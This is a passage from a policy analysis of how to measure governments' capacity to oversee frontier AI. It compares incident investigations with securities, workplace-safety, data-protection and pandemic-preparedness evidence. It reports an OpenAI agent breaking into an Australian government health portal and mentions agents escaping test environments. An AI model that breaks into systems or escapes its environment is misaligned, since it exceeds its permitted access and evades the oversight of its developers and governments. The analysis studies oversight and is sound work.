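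Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. He announced a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency (Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026)). He told reporters that the investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). A separate taskforce reviewed how the government handles such cases. The government could examine its own servers without anyone's permission, but OpenAI held the evidence about the agent and said it was providing technical information.

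By 10 November the review was finished and the government had accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The government promised a new AI safety regulator that could test models and impose significant penalties, under a law it plans to introduce in 2027. Accounts differ on how firmly it has committed to compulsory reporting. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue, but UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, reports that the review only asked the government to consider such a duty.

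The review had a clear consequence but did not meet the whole definition. The government had not released the full report when it announced its response, so outsiders could not check the review's findings. Most of the timeline is public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the emails. OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

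### What a count of investigations hides

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | 11–13 July 2026 | 19 June 2026 |
| Who detected it first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| How a government learned of it | OpenAI told the European Commission in July | OpenAI emailed an Australian agency on 10 September |
| Official action | EU requests for information; Senate letter; FTC inquiry into the industry | Forensic investigation of government systems; rapid review |
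| Result by early December | No official findings reported | 18 recommendations accepted; new law planned |
| Did a government find out for itself? | No | No |

A count of everything the press has called an investigation or a probe would include at least three for Hugging Face (the Senate's, the FTC's and the Commission's) and two for Medicare (the forensic investigation and the review). Under the stricter definition, neither case has a completed investigation on the public record. The choice of definition therefore affects whether governments look busy or idle, and neither count includes the fact in the table's last row.

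That fact reflects worse on Australia than on the Commission. A government doesn't normally watch a private company's servers, so the Commission shouldn't be expected to have noticed an attack on Hugging Face. The Medicare portal, however, belonged to the Australian government, which did not know for 83 days that anyone had broken into it. The portal was an old system that held no personal data, and Marles called the impact relatively minor. A government with limited staff may reasonably watch such a system less closely than one that holds patients' records. But the government learned of the break-in only because OpenAI looked for it and chose to report it.

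The discovery of the Medicare incident also depended on the Hugging Face case. If the July attack had gone unnoticed, OpenAI might not have reviewed its agents' past activity, and the Medicare incident would probably be missing from every count.

### How accident investigators get a denominator

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and meets all four requirements. It can subpoena evidence, determines the probable cause and publishes its reports. It cannot fine anyone, but the Department of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to recommendations the Board makes to it.

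The most useful feature of the NTSB for measuring capacity is its legal duty to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States. Its regulations define an accident as one in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, and they require the operator to notify the Board immediately. The Board's completed investigations can therefore be compared with a total number of accidents that it does not choose. If 1,000 accidents happened in a year and the Board had finished 900 investigations, anyone could see that 100 were outstanding. Its work on road crashes is harder to judge this way because it selects which crashes to investigate.

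No AI body has such a duty, and no public list shows how many AI incidents there have been. When the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for that number, which is the denominator for this indicator, it had to rely on their answers. The open letter that Uuk describes warns that the strictest duties under the AI Act depend on developers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. An aviation investigator can take the flight recorder from the wreckage and read it. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is the record of its actions, which is usually on the developer's computers.

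A fixed threshold would also determine what to count. Albanese named three other Australian websites that the agents might have interacted with, but Marles said those interactions appeared entirely normal and involved only public information. Australia had four incidents if these are included, but only one if the threshold is unauthorised access to someone else's system.

The comparison with aviation also weakens the case for judging a state by whether it detects incidents itself. The NTSB usually learns of accidents from operators and other authorities, and nobody considers it weak for that reason. The test should be whether the state would still find out if the company preferred not to tell it. An airline can hardly hide a crash and must by law report one. OpenAI had no such duty in Australia, and almost nobody else could have seen what its agent had done.

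A legal duty to report could have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI took after recording the incident, but not the 54 days before that, when the company had not yet noticed it. To shorten that earlier period, the government would have needed to monitor its own systems better or require developers to monitor their agents.

### When the number of incidents rises

An increase in recorded incidents may mean that AI has become more dangerous or that people have become better at noticing incidents. OpenAI's review illustrates the problem. About a week before Albanese's press conference, the company had disclosed six other cases of misbehaviour by its agents, ITPro reports. A chart by date of disclosure would show a surge in September 2026, but at least one incident, the Medicare one, happened in June. Charting incidents by the date they happened avoids this mistake, but the latest months will always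 look safer than they were because some of their incidents are not yet known.

How quickly companies report incidents to the government can help show whether a rise in recorded incidents reflects better reporting or greater danger. If reporting has become faster, better reporting probably accounts for part of the increase, but if it is as slow as before, greater danger becomes more likely. The delay has to be measured from the day the company discovered the incident. If it were measured from the day of the event, the average delay would increase when a company searched its old records and found incidents from months earlier, even though regulators should want companies to search.

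Splitting the delay into stages also shows who was responsible for it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to record the event and another 29 to tell the government, and the news took another 9 to reach the prime minister's office. Only the last nine days directly measure how the Australian government handled the information it had. If that last stage took one day in a similar incident in 2027, that would be good evidence of improvement, even if the number of investigations had not changed.

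The share of incidents investigated corrects for changes in the number of incidents a government knows about. Suppose a government learns of 5 serious incidents in one year and investigates 1, then learns of 15 the next year and investigates 12. The share rises from 20 to 80 per cent, so the government is keeping up better with the cases it knows about. These figures don't show whether AI became more dangerous. If 50 serious incidents happened in the first year and 15 in the second, AI became much safer even though the recorded number tripled.

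A government could also raise the share of known incidents it investigates by learning of fewer incidents. One that hears of two incidents and investigates both scores 100 per cent, while one that hears of 20 and investigates 10 scores 50 per cent, despite investigating five times as many. As with enforcement, the share doesn't show how likely the government is to detect an incident. A government could start to estimate that likelihood by recording who first noticed each known incident. If it is always a developer, a victim or a journalist, the government is probably missing the incidents that none of them notices or chooses to report.

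## What resources and enforcement counts have predicted for other regulators

Many older regulators have much longer records than any AI body, and some work in fields where outsiders measure the results. For example, insurers record workplace injury claims, and stock exchanges record how many companies sell shares. Such figures can serve as an independent measure of results, which frontier AI lacks. Most studies that have used them this way tested either resources or enforcement, so they show whether one indicator predicts results but seldom whether it predicts them better than the other.

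### Securities regulators' budgets and staff

Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, tested whether countries that devote more resources to their securities regulators, which police the trade in shares and bonds, have stronger stock markets. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006) had scored regulators on their formal legal position, such as their independence and their powers to investigate and order remedies. They had concluded that enforcement by public bodies mattered little, and the World Bank had adopted that view. But the scores did not measure whether regulators used their powers, and many never do.

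Jackson and Roe instead measured each regulator's staff relative to population and its budget relative to GDP. Their main sample had staff figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34. Countries differed widely. Canada had nearly 39 securities staff per million people, while Spain, with a comparable GDP, had just over 8. Jackson and Roe compared the staff and budget figures with the total value of listed shares, trading volume, the number of domestic listed firms and the number of companies going public.

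When Jackson and Roe repeated the earlier tests with resources included, resources were statistically significant (unlikely to be a chance result) in 14 of 16 cases, and legal powers in only 3 of 12. In a fuller analysis, a budget one standard deviation higher was associated with a stock market nearly twice as large relative to GDP. One standard deviation was $108,600 per billion dollars of GDP, while the average budget was about $87,000 (estimated from France's $28,900, which was roughly a third of the average). An average country would therefore have to more than double its budget to increase it by one standard deviation.

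France also shows that legal powers and resources can rank regulators differently. Its regulator scored well above average on legal powers despite its small budget, while the Dutch regulator had slightly below-average powers and well above-average resources. If resources are the better guide, an analyst who looked only at legal powers would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

A few unusual countries influence the results. Hong Kong has both a huge stock market and a heavily staffed regulator. The reported budget of Nigeria's regulator, relative to GDP, was four times the US figure, which Jackson and Roe thought might reflect a misplaced decimal point, corruption or paid jobs that involved no work. They reran their fullest tests with two statistical methods that limit the influence of extreme values. Resources remained significant in 71 per cent of the tests with one method and 50 per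 cent with the other. Leaving out only Nigeria strengthened the results.

A more serious weakness is that large markets may cause large budgets, since a country with many shareholders has more reason to pay for a regulator to protect them. Jackson and Roe expect causation to run both ways, but they point out that budgets do not simply follow markets. Congress cut the funding of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) while shares were doing well in the 1990s and raised it after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

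The dates of the data are also a problem for forecasters. Jackson and Roe took most of their resource figures from a 2006 survey, but the market figures in their fuller analysis are from 2004. They therefore showed that well-resourced regulators and large markets occur together, but not that a regulator's budget predicts the later size of its market.

The size of a stock market is also an indirect measure of a regulator's ability. Market efficiency and stability are closer to what a regulator is supposed to achieve, and resources did not closely predict either. Similarly, finding that countries with well-funded AI offices have large AI industries would be very weak evidence that those offices could restrain a developer.

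Other evidence suggests that public enforcement matters, although it does not always concern resources. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) describes later studies that contradict the claim that public enforcement has negligible effects. Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer's *Coase versus the Coasians* compares Poland and the Czech Republic in the 1990s. In Poland, a highly motivated regulator enforced the rules strictly and the stock market grew rapidly, while in the Czech Republic regulation was hands-off and the market stagnated. Both countries were leaving communism, but they differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the regulator's motivation made the difference, budget figures would not have measured it.

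### A well-funded regulator that brought few cases

Jackson and Roe considered using enforcement actions, fines and convictions instead of resources, but decided against it because many countries had no data, a low count might mean that nobody dared to break the rules, and regulators in countries such as Britain and Japan relied heavily on informal pressure. In earlier work they cite, Jackson found that Britain and the United States had similar resources but that the United States imposed many more public sanctions.

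In *Law and the Market*, Coffee (2007) also distinguished what regulators spend from the penalties they impose, and found that the United States stood out far more for its penalties than for its spending. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks as well as securities, preferred to supervise firms closely and settle problems early. It won its first criminal conviction for insider dealing (trading on confidential information) only in 2009.

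The low number of cases was defensible if the supervision worked. It did not work in at least one important case, that of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that failed after running short of funding in 2007. According to 4NI's *FSA Admits 'Failings' Over Northern Rock* (2008), the FSA's internal auditors found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough on how changing markets threatened its business model, and that too few resources had gone directly into supervising the bank. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* adds that key meetings went unrecorded.

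The FSA's overall budget could not have shown that the team supervising Northern Rock was thinly staffed. The number of enforcement cases would have been little help either, since properly questioning the bank's managers would not have produced a case. Someone would have needed to examine the supervision itself, such as how often the team met the bank and whether it followed up on what it learned.

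A regulator that brings many cases can also miss an important one. The SEC received repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud but failed to uncover it before he confessed in December 2008. So although Northern Rock shows that a regulator with a large budget can seriously neglect a particular firm, it does not show that Britain would have been safer with American enforcement totals.

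A lack of resources does not always lead to neglect, because a regulator can concentrate on the worst cases. *The road not taken*, a comparison of the SEC's accounting cases with shareholders' class actions, found that limited resources did not critically undermine the SEC's ability to detect the more serious misreporting. The SEC's cases involved larger sums and longer periods of misreporting than the class actions did. However, the comparison covers only cases that were brought, so it leaves out undetected fraud.

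### Workplace inspections and injuries

The best evidence that an output affects an outcome comes from workplace safety. Inspectors normally choose dangerous workplaces, so a simple comparison would show more injuries at inspected sites and might make inspections look harmful. Choosing sites at random largely removes this problem.

California's safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that received a random inspection with 409 similar ones that did not. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces (margin of error about 2 to 18 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The study found no evidence that inspections harmed jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

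The researchers chose comparison firms by matching on industry, region and other characteristics, not at random. The US Department of Labor explains, in a review under the same title, that they had to do this because they did not know the full list from which the agency had drawn its random sites. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to carry out inspections, so the comparison group may have included firms that the agency had selected but never inspected. The department rated the evidence of a causal effect as moderate.

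A later federal study was much larger and properly randomized. It covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates, some of which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had randomly chosen to inspect between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the philanthropy that supported the research, reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent over the inspection year and the following three. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 7 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

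Inspectors reached only about 80 per cent of the workplaces chosen in the lottery, and inspection reduced injuries there by an estimated 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. Within the following three years, they also inspected 24 per cent of the workplaces that had not been chosen, which made the two groups more alike and probably hid part of the effect.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used the same programme's random inspections and estimated a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, or 9 per cent, over five years. Part of the gap may be due to differences in the period studied and in how the analyses handled workplaces that were not drawn for inspection but were inspected later. The direction of the effect is consistent across the three analyses, but its size is uncertain.

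An OSHA inspection cost about $3,400, so on these estimates $340,000 would pay for 100 inspections and prevent between 80 and 240 serious injuries over the next few years. This calculation quantifies the links between an input (spending), an output (inspections) and an outcome (injuries prevented). Nobody can yet make such a calculation for an AI evaluation.

Even in this favourable case, the number of inspections is an incomplete measure of the agency's ability. Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would do the most good. At that upper limit, an agency that replaced 100 average inspections with 60 well-chosen ones would prevent 288 injuries instead of 240, but an analyst who counted only inspections would conclude that it had become weaker.

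Johnson and colleagues found that inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. That is encouraging for AI regulators, who may be able to tell which models are most dangerous without being able to estimate how much an inspection would reduce the danger. But OSHA could base its predictions on years of injury records, and a new AI model has no such history.

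### How a fine affects other companies

A fine can change the behaviour of companies that did not receive it. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, measured this effect at 217 large American pulp and paper mills under 23 regulatory authorities. The mills had to report their water pollution every month. Shimshack and Ward used about 33,000 monthly observations from 1990 to 1996 to see how pollution changed at a fined mill and at other mills under the same authority.

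An additional fine reduced the statewide probability of a violation by an estimated 64 per cent in the following year and 27 per cent in the year after that. The effect on other mills was almost as strong as the effect on the fined mill. On average, slightly more than 2 per cent of mills were in violation in any month. A 64 per cent reduction would lower a 2 per cent rate to about 0.7 per cent.

Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine. A combined count of fines and notices would therefore have mixed an output that changed conduct with one that apparently did not. The law already required an inspection of each major mill at least once a year, so Shimshack and Ward measured only the effect of additional inspections. Ending the required inspections might have done much more damage than this result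 suggests, because inspections also checked whether mills' reports were accurate.

Those reports are the study's main weakness. A mill that feared a fine might have under-reported its pollution instead of reducing it, and the data would still have shown an improvement. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported different results when an inspector was present, including in the year after a fine, and found no significant difference. They also point out that employees faced criminal penalties for false reports. But inspectors had to discuss their plans with a mill's managers beforehand, so a mill could have passed this check by cleaning up just for the visit.

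Authorities also did not issue fines at random. Only eight of the 23 fined any mill for the pollution studied. A state that began issuing fines may have become stricter in other ways at the same time, for example by privately threatening mills, so the estimate could include the effect of those threats.

Shimshack and Ward (2008) found that fines reduced pollution significantly even in an industry where most plants already complied. The usual theory predicts that only violators respond to a fine, and only until they meet the legal limit. A count of violations excludes any improvement by plants already within the limit, so it can understate how much enforcement reduces pollution.

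### Fines and staff at data-protection authorities

The closest European precedent for the AI Act is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It also allows fines based on a company's worldwide turnover and applies to many of the same companies. National authorities enforce it. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead, so Ireland's authority leads for Meta, Google and many other American technology companies.

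In its 2024 report on the GDPR, the European Commission counted more than 6,600 fines worth about €4.2 billion since the law took effect in 2018. Germany's federal and state authorities had issued the most fines, over 2,100, while Ireland's authority had imposed the largest total, about €2.8 billion. The German authorities together had more than 1,000 staff, roughly five times as many as Ireland's. A prediction based on staff numbers would therefore have been right about which country issued more fines but wrong about which imposed the larger total.

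Most of this difference comes from the cases available to each country. A German state authority that deals mostly with local businesses cannot fine Meta a billion euros, however capable it is. Almost all of Luxembourg's total of about €746 million came from a single fine against Amazon in 2021. Without that fine, the same authority with the same staff would have had a total near zero.

A fine may also result from the decisions of more than one authority. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. Its draft decision had not proposed a fine, but the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, required it to impose one. Treating the full amount as a measure of Ireland's capacity would overstate what the Irish authority chose to do.

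These figures show that conversion depends on which companies a body supervises and which other bodies can overrule it, as well as on money and staff. They do not test either indicator against a criterion, because the number and value of fines do not measure whether people's data is safer. A better comparison would be to give several authorities similar complaints and record how long each took, whether it found the violation and whether its decision survived in court.

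The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models centrally, so no small country has to supervise most of the largest companies. But a few decisions can still dominate the total fines. If the Commission fines one large developer in 2028 and none in 2029, the drop will be very weak evidence that its ability to enforce the rules has changed.

### When a count becomes a target

An indicator may predict ability well until people start rewarding officials for a high score. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now refers to the broader rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, adds that using an indicator to make important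 decisions can damage the work itself, as when teachers teach to the test.

*Reporting Agency Performance* (Velikonja 2016) examined the SEC's enforcement statistics from 2000 to 2014. The SEC publicised its annual total of enforcement actions as evidence of success. Velikonja found that it often counted the same misconduct more than once, first when it sued somebody in court and again when it barred that person from the industry based on the court case. The total also gave routine cases against companies that had failed to file reports the same weight as complex fraud cases. When she separated these categories, much of the growth the SEC had claimed disappeared.

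Her study shows that the total poorly measured how much enforcement took place. The study does not show how much fraud the SEC deterred, so even the corrected count may be a poor measure of ability. The repeated tests of Kimi K3 suggest that AI bodies could inflate their totals in the same way.

Deadlines can affect a regulator's decisions as well as its statistics. Since 1992, American law has tied fees from drug companies to targets for how quickly the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the two months before the deadline. It estimated that drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from 1.3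 to 27.8 times.

FDA officials disputed the data in the same journal, and the study cannot prove that haste caused the problems, because difficult drugs might also take longer to review. But AI testing carries a similar danger. If a minister rewards an institute for reporting before every launch, more reports will probably arrive before launch, but some may be early because the testers stopped before giving the model enough attempts to reveal a dangerous ability.

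#### Can inputs be gamed?

Governments can manipulate inputs too, sometimes more easily than outputs, since no one has to test a model. An office can call its policy advisers "technical staff", count people on loan from other departments, or absorb an existing team and announce the result as growth. Ministers can present several years of funding as one large sum. Jackson and Roe warned that agencies may fill posts with political allies who do little, which would make even accurate budget and headcount figures misleading.

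Relabelling staff to meet an input target usually does less harm than chasing an output target, because the staff keep doing the same work. A false count of engineers misleads outsiders, but a rushed evaluation can also mislead the minister deciding whether a model is safe. An input target can still damage the work if an office meets it by hiring weaker candidates or keeping staff who should leave.

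Clear definitions limit both kinds of manipulation. For instance, an office could report how many people have personally run an evaluation in the past year, which would be harder to inflate than a count of "technical staff". Auditors could also repeat a few randomly chosen evaluations, though they would need access to the same version of the model. An office that knew auditors might repeat its work would have less reason to do it badly.

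### What applies to frontier AI

The results from these older fields suggest that enforcement can change companies' conduct and that resources are informative about regulation even after accounting for formal powers. It is reasonable to expect both to be true of AI, but we can't infer the size of the effects from these results. For example, a 9 per cent fall in injuries at American workplaces can't be used to estimate how much an evaluation would reduce the risk from a frontier model.

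The small number of frontier developers makes similar studies almost impossible. Suppose there are ten, each with a 20 per cent chance of a serious incident in a year, and a regulator inspects five at random. If inspections reduced the risk by 9 per cent, to 18.2 per cent, the five inspected companies would average 0.91 incidents a year and the other five would average 1. No one could distinguish that difference from luck, since even a lottery among more than 13,000 workplaces fell just short of a statistically significant result.

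Regulators could instead get more data from each company. They might test a model's safeguards with 1,000 attacks before ordering a change and 1,000 afterwards, and compare the success rates. This would show whether those safeguards had improved, but not whether the order was the cause, since the developer might have made the change anyway. It also would not show whether the company had become more careful in general.

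Comparing countries is equally difficult. Jackson and Roe needed dozens of securities regulators to find a pattern, and one or two unusual countries still affected it. Only three AI bodies are well known, so any pattern among them would reflect their different mandates more than the effect of money or staff.

The effect of a fine on other companies may transfer better. Paper mills learned from what happened to their neighbours, and AI developers almost certainly follow one another's legal troubles at least as closely. The Commission also has jurisdiction over every developer that sells its models in the EU, so a first fine could influence all of them. The annual count of fines would then greatly understate its importance. By the same reasoning, developers would learn from a long run of unpunished violations that the rules have little force.

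However, deterrence depends on companies being able to comply. Shimshack and Ward treated pollution above the limit as mostly a choice, influenced by production and maintenance decisions, because truly accidental violations were unusual. But an AI developer may not know how to stop its agents from escaping a test environment, or may not realise that they have escaped. A fine could persuade the developer to spend more on monitoring and report incidents sooner, but the developer cannot apply a technical solution that nobody has found. Enforcement is therefore likely to have more effect on duties that companies already know how to meet, such as reporting incidents, than on how the models behave.

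Rapid AI development also makes any result go out of date sooner. The effect of a fine on the mills fell by more than half in its second year, even though the industry's main pollutants and legal duties were well established. AI developers release new models within months, and a test that was demanding for one model may be too easy for its successor. An office's record from two years earlier could show that its staff know how to bring a case or complete a difficult test, but it would take newer evidence to show whether they can do the same with current models.

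## Pandemic preparedness scores and what they predicted

In October 2019, about two months before the first reports of COVID-19, three organisations published scores for how well 195 countries could prevent and handle epidemics. The pandemic then tested nearly all of those countries within a few months. Few measures of state capacity have been tested so directly. Most early studies concluded that the scores had failed to predict how countries would fare. Several later studies concluded that the scores had succeeded, largely because they compared the scores with a different outcome.

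### How the index scored countries

The Global Health Security Index is a project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. According to the Center for Health Security's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics*, the 2019 edition had six categories, 34 indicators and 140 questions, and it used only public sources and data from international organisations. Five of the categories cover preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick and complying with international norms. The sixth, the "risk environment", covers wider conditions such as the effectiveness of government, inequality and public confidence in the state.

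The indicators differ in how close they come to showing that a country can actually do something.

| Kind of indicator | Examples from the index | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Emergency preparedness and response planning; cross-border agreements for emergencies | Whether officials will follow the plan |
| Resources | Epidemiology workforce; capacity of hospitals and clinics | Whether anyone will use them well |
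| Demonstrated performance | Immunisation; exercises of the emergency plan | Whether the country can do as well against an unfamiliar disease |

Plans and resources make up most of the index. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) call it an inventory of what each country has available and say that its makers never intended it to predict how a country would respond in a crisis. They also acknowledge that it may miss capacities a country has but has not documented. Three of the researchers work at NTI, so they have some interest in defending the index.

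The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average country scored about 40. The United States led four of the six categories, including detection, where it scored 98.2, and the United Kingdom led rapid response. Both did worse on risk environment, where the United States ranked 19th and the United Kingdom 26th. The index's main finding was that no country, including the United States, was fully prepared.

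### The early verdict

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared the scores with results as of 15 May 2020 in 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It ranked each country on cases per million people, deaths per million, recoveries as a share of cases, and tests per thousand people, and averaged the four ranks. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the index, came first. The United States came 32nd and Britain 35th, while the Netherlands, third on the index, came last. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, so countries that the index rated as better prepared tended to do worse.

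This was a poor measure. Britain's recovery rate came out at 0.45 per cent and New Zealand's at 124 per cent, figures that can only reflect how the two countries kept records. Counting cases also penalised countries that tested widely. Iceland, which had tested far more of its population than any other country in the comparison, ranked 35th of 36 on cases but 13th on deaths.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, used simpler outcomes: how soon a country detected its first case, and its reported deaths per million by 1 July 2020. Countries with more air traffic from the affected Chinese cities found their first case sooner, and the index added very little to that prediction. Higher index scores were correlated with more deaths (0.31), as were higher scores on the Joint External Evaluation, the World Health Organization's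 own assessment of preparedness (0.37). But when Haider and colleagues put the scores into a statistical model together with the share of people aged 65 and over, only age predicted deaths, which suggests the index was uninformative about them. Each extra percentage point of older people was associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher.

The results also depended on when deaths were counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the major EU countries and Britain, higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher scores now went with lower death rates, although the scores themselves had not changed.

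### The *Lancet* analysis

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues ran a much more careful test in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*Lancet*, 2022), using data on 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They measured how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died, which separates preventing the disease from treating it. Governments had not counted most infections, so the study used modelled estimates corrected for under-reported deaths.

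They then estimated what each country's results would have been with world-average values for factors mostly outside its government's control. These included income, altitude and season for infections, and age, income, body weight and smoking for deaths among the infected. Age alone accounted for 47 per cent of the differences between countries in how deadly an infection was. Finally, they checked whether the adjusted results varied with preparedness, health-care capacity and social and political conditions.

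Neither the Global Health Security Index nor the Joint External Evaluation, nor any of their components, had a meaningful association with infections or with deaths among the infected. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored poorly but kept both fairly low.

Trust predicted infections better than preparedness scores did. Countries where people trusted their government, and especially one another, had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. The study compared whole countries at one time, so it could not show that trust caused the difference. If it did, raising trust in government everywhere to at least the Danish level might have prevented 13 per cent of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust between people might have prevented 40 per cent. Trust had no clear association with the share of infected people who died, possibly because people's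 behaviour determines how far a virus spreads but matters less once a patient is in hospital.

### Why changing the criterion changed the verdict

Ledesma and colleagues argued that the early studies had punished countries for counting their dead properly and for having old populations. They used excess deaths, the difference between how many people died from all causes and how many would have died in normal times. A country does not have to test anyone for COVID-19 for a death to appear in this figure. To allow for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

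ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (US death rate at that age × people of that age)

Two hypothetical countries illustrate what each correction does. One has a high preparedness score and an old population, and the other has a low score and a young population.

| Per million people | High score, old population | Low score, young population |
|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 1,800 | 300 |
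| Excess deaths | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Deaths expected at US rates for each age | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Excess deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.5 | 1.5 |

On reported deaths, the well-prepared country looks six times worse than the other. Much of that gap exists because it recorded 90 per cent of its deaths while the other recorded 20 per cent. On excess deaths, it looks only a third worse. Its population is also much older, so the same epidemic would be expected to cause four times as many deaths there. After adjusting for age as well, its result is three times better than the other country's, so the change of measure alone reverses the ranking.

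The real figures moved in the same direction. Across 183 countries, Ledesma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 between the index and excess deaths before adjusting for age, and −0.39 afterwards. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* separates the effect of correcting for missing data from that of correcting for age, using deaths 300 days after each country's first reported case. An index score 10 points higher was associated with 3 per cent more reported deaths, 7 per cent fewer after correction for missing data, and 10 per cent fewer after a further correction for age. Only the last result was distinguishable from no effect, and the margin was narrow.

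### How far the reply succeeds

The corrections explain why the early studies went wrong, but not the disagreement with the *Lancet* analysis, which had already accounted for under-reporting and age. Different data sources do not explain it either, because both teams used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre.

Part of the answer may be that the *Lancet* study by Bollyky and colleagues analysed infections per person and deaths per infection separately. Multiplied together, these give deaths per person. If better preparation lowered each by 5 per cent, either effect might be too small to detect, but together they would cut deaths per person by almost 10 per cent. The study also adjusted for more background conditions. That protects against crediting preparedness with the benefits of wealth, but it could hide a real effect if richer countries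 do better partly because they prepare.

The favourable result also depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced their own with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the association disappeared. All three sets of estimates rely on models for most of sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia, which lack reliable death records. For countries with low scores, Ledesma and colleagues' estimates are generally two to three times as high as the World Health Organization's. They suspect that the other two models rely too much on reported deaths. This is plausible, because post-mortem studies in Africa have found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as governments reported, but nobody can check which estimates are right for most of these countries.

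Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures, so some were likely to look significant by chance. To guard against this, they counted a result only if chance would produce one as strong less than 0.09 per cent of the time. After adjusting for national income, the figure for the overall score was 0.15 per cent, which narrowly misses that cutoff. Of the six categories, only the risk environment met the threshold, and it was also the only one whose association survived with the other two sets of death estimates.

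A newer test gives the index more support. *The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, summarises their 2025 study, which used pre-pandemic scores, adjusted for income and corruption, and analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other places. Outside the islands, higher scores predicted fewer excess deaths. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher would mean about 27 fewer. Among islands, the scores did not predict excess deaths, and average mortality was 59 per 100,000, against 193 elsewhere. New Zealand and Iceland, whose success in 2020 had cast doubt on the index, are both islands that could close their borders. Britain could have closed its borders too but did badly, so governments still had to use the option that geography gave them.

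Whether the scores predicted outcomes is still disputed. Boyd and colleagues cite a 2024 article by several members of the *Lancet* team, who insist that such tests must account properly for national income. Income is hard to separate from preparedness, partly because rich countries could buy vaccines first. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, overstates the case in saying that studies have found no association between preparedness measures and outcomes, since some did find one. The fairest reading is that higher scores probably went with somewhat lower mortality outside islands, but were a weak guide to any particular country. Even the favourable correlation of −0.39 means that the index accounts for only about 15 per cent (0.39²) of the variation between countries.

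#### Did plans, resources or performance predict best?

Ledesma and colleagues also published correlations for single indicators, which allow a rough comparison of the three kinds. Among the resources, hospital and clinic capacity had one of the stronger associations with lower mortality (−0.41), while the epidemiology workforce had a weaker one (−0.11). Neither measure of performance, exercises of the emergency plan (−0.12) or immunisation (−0.14), had a stronger association than emergency planning (−0.27). The correlations for workforce, exercises and immunisation were too weak to rule out chance.

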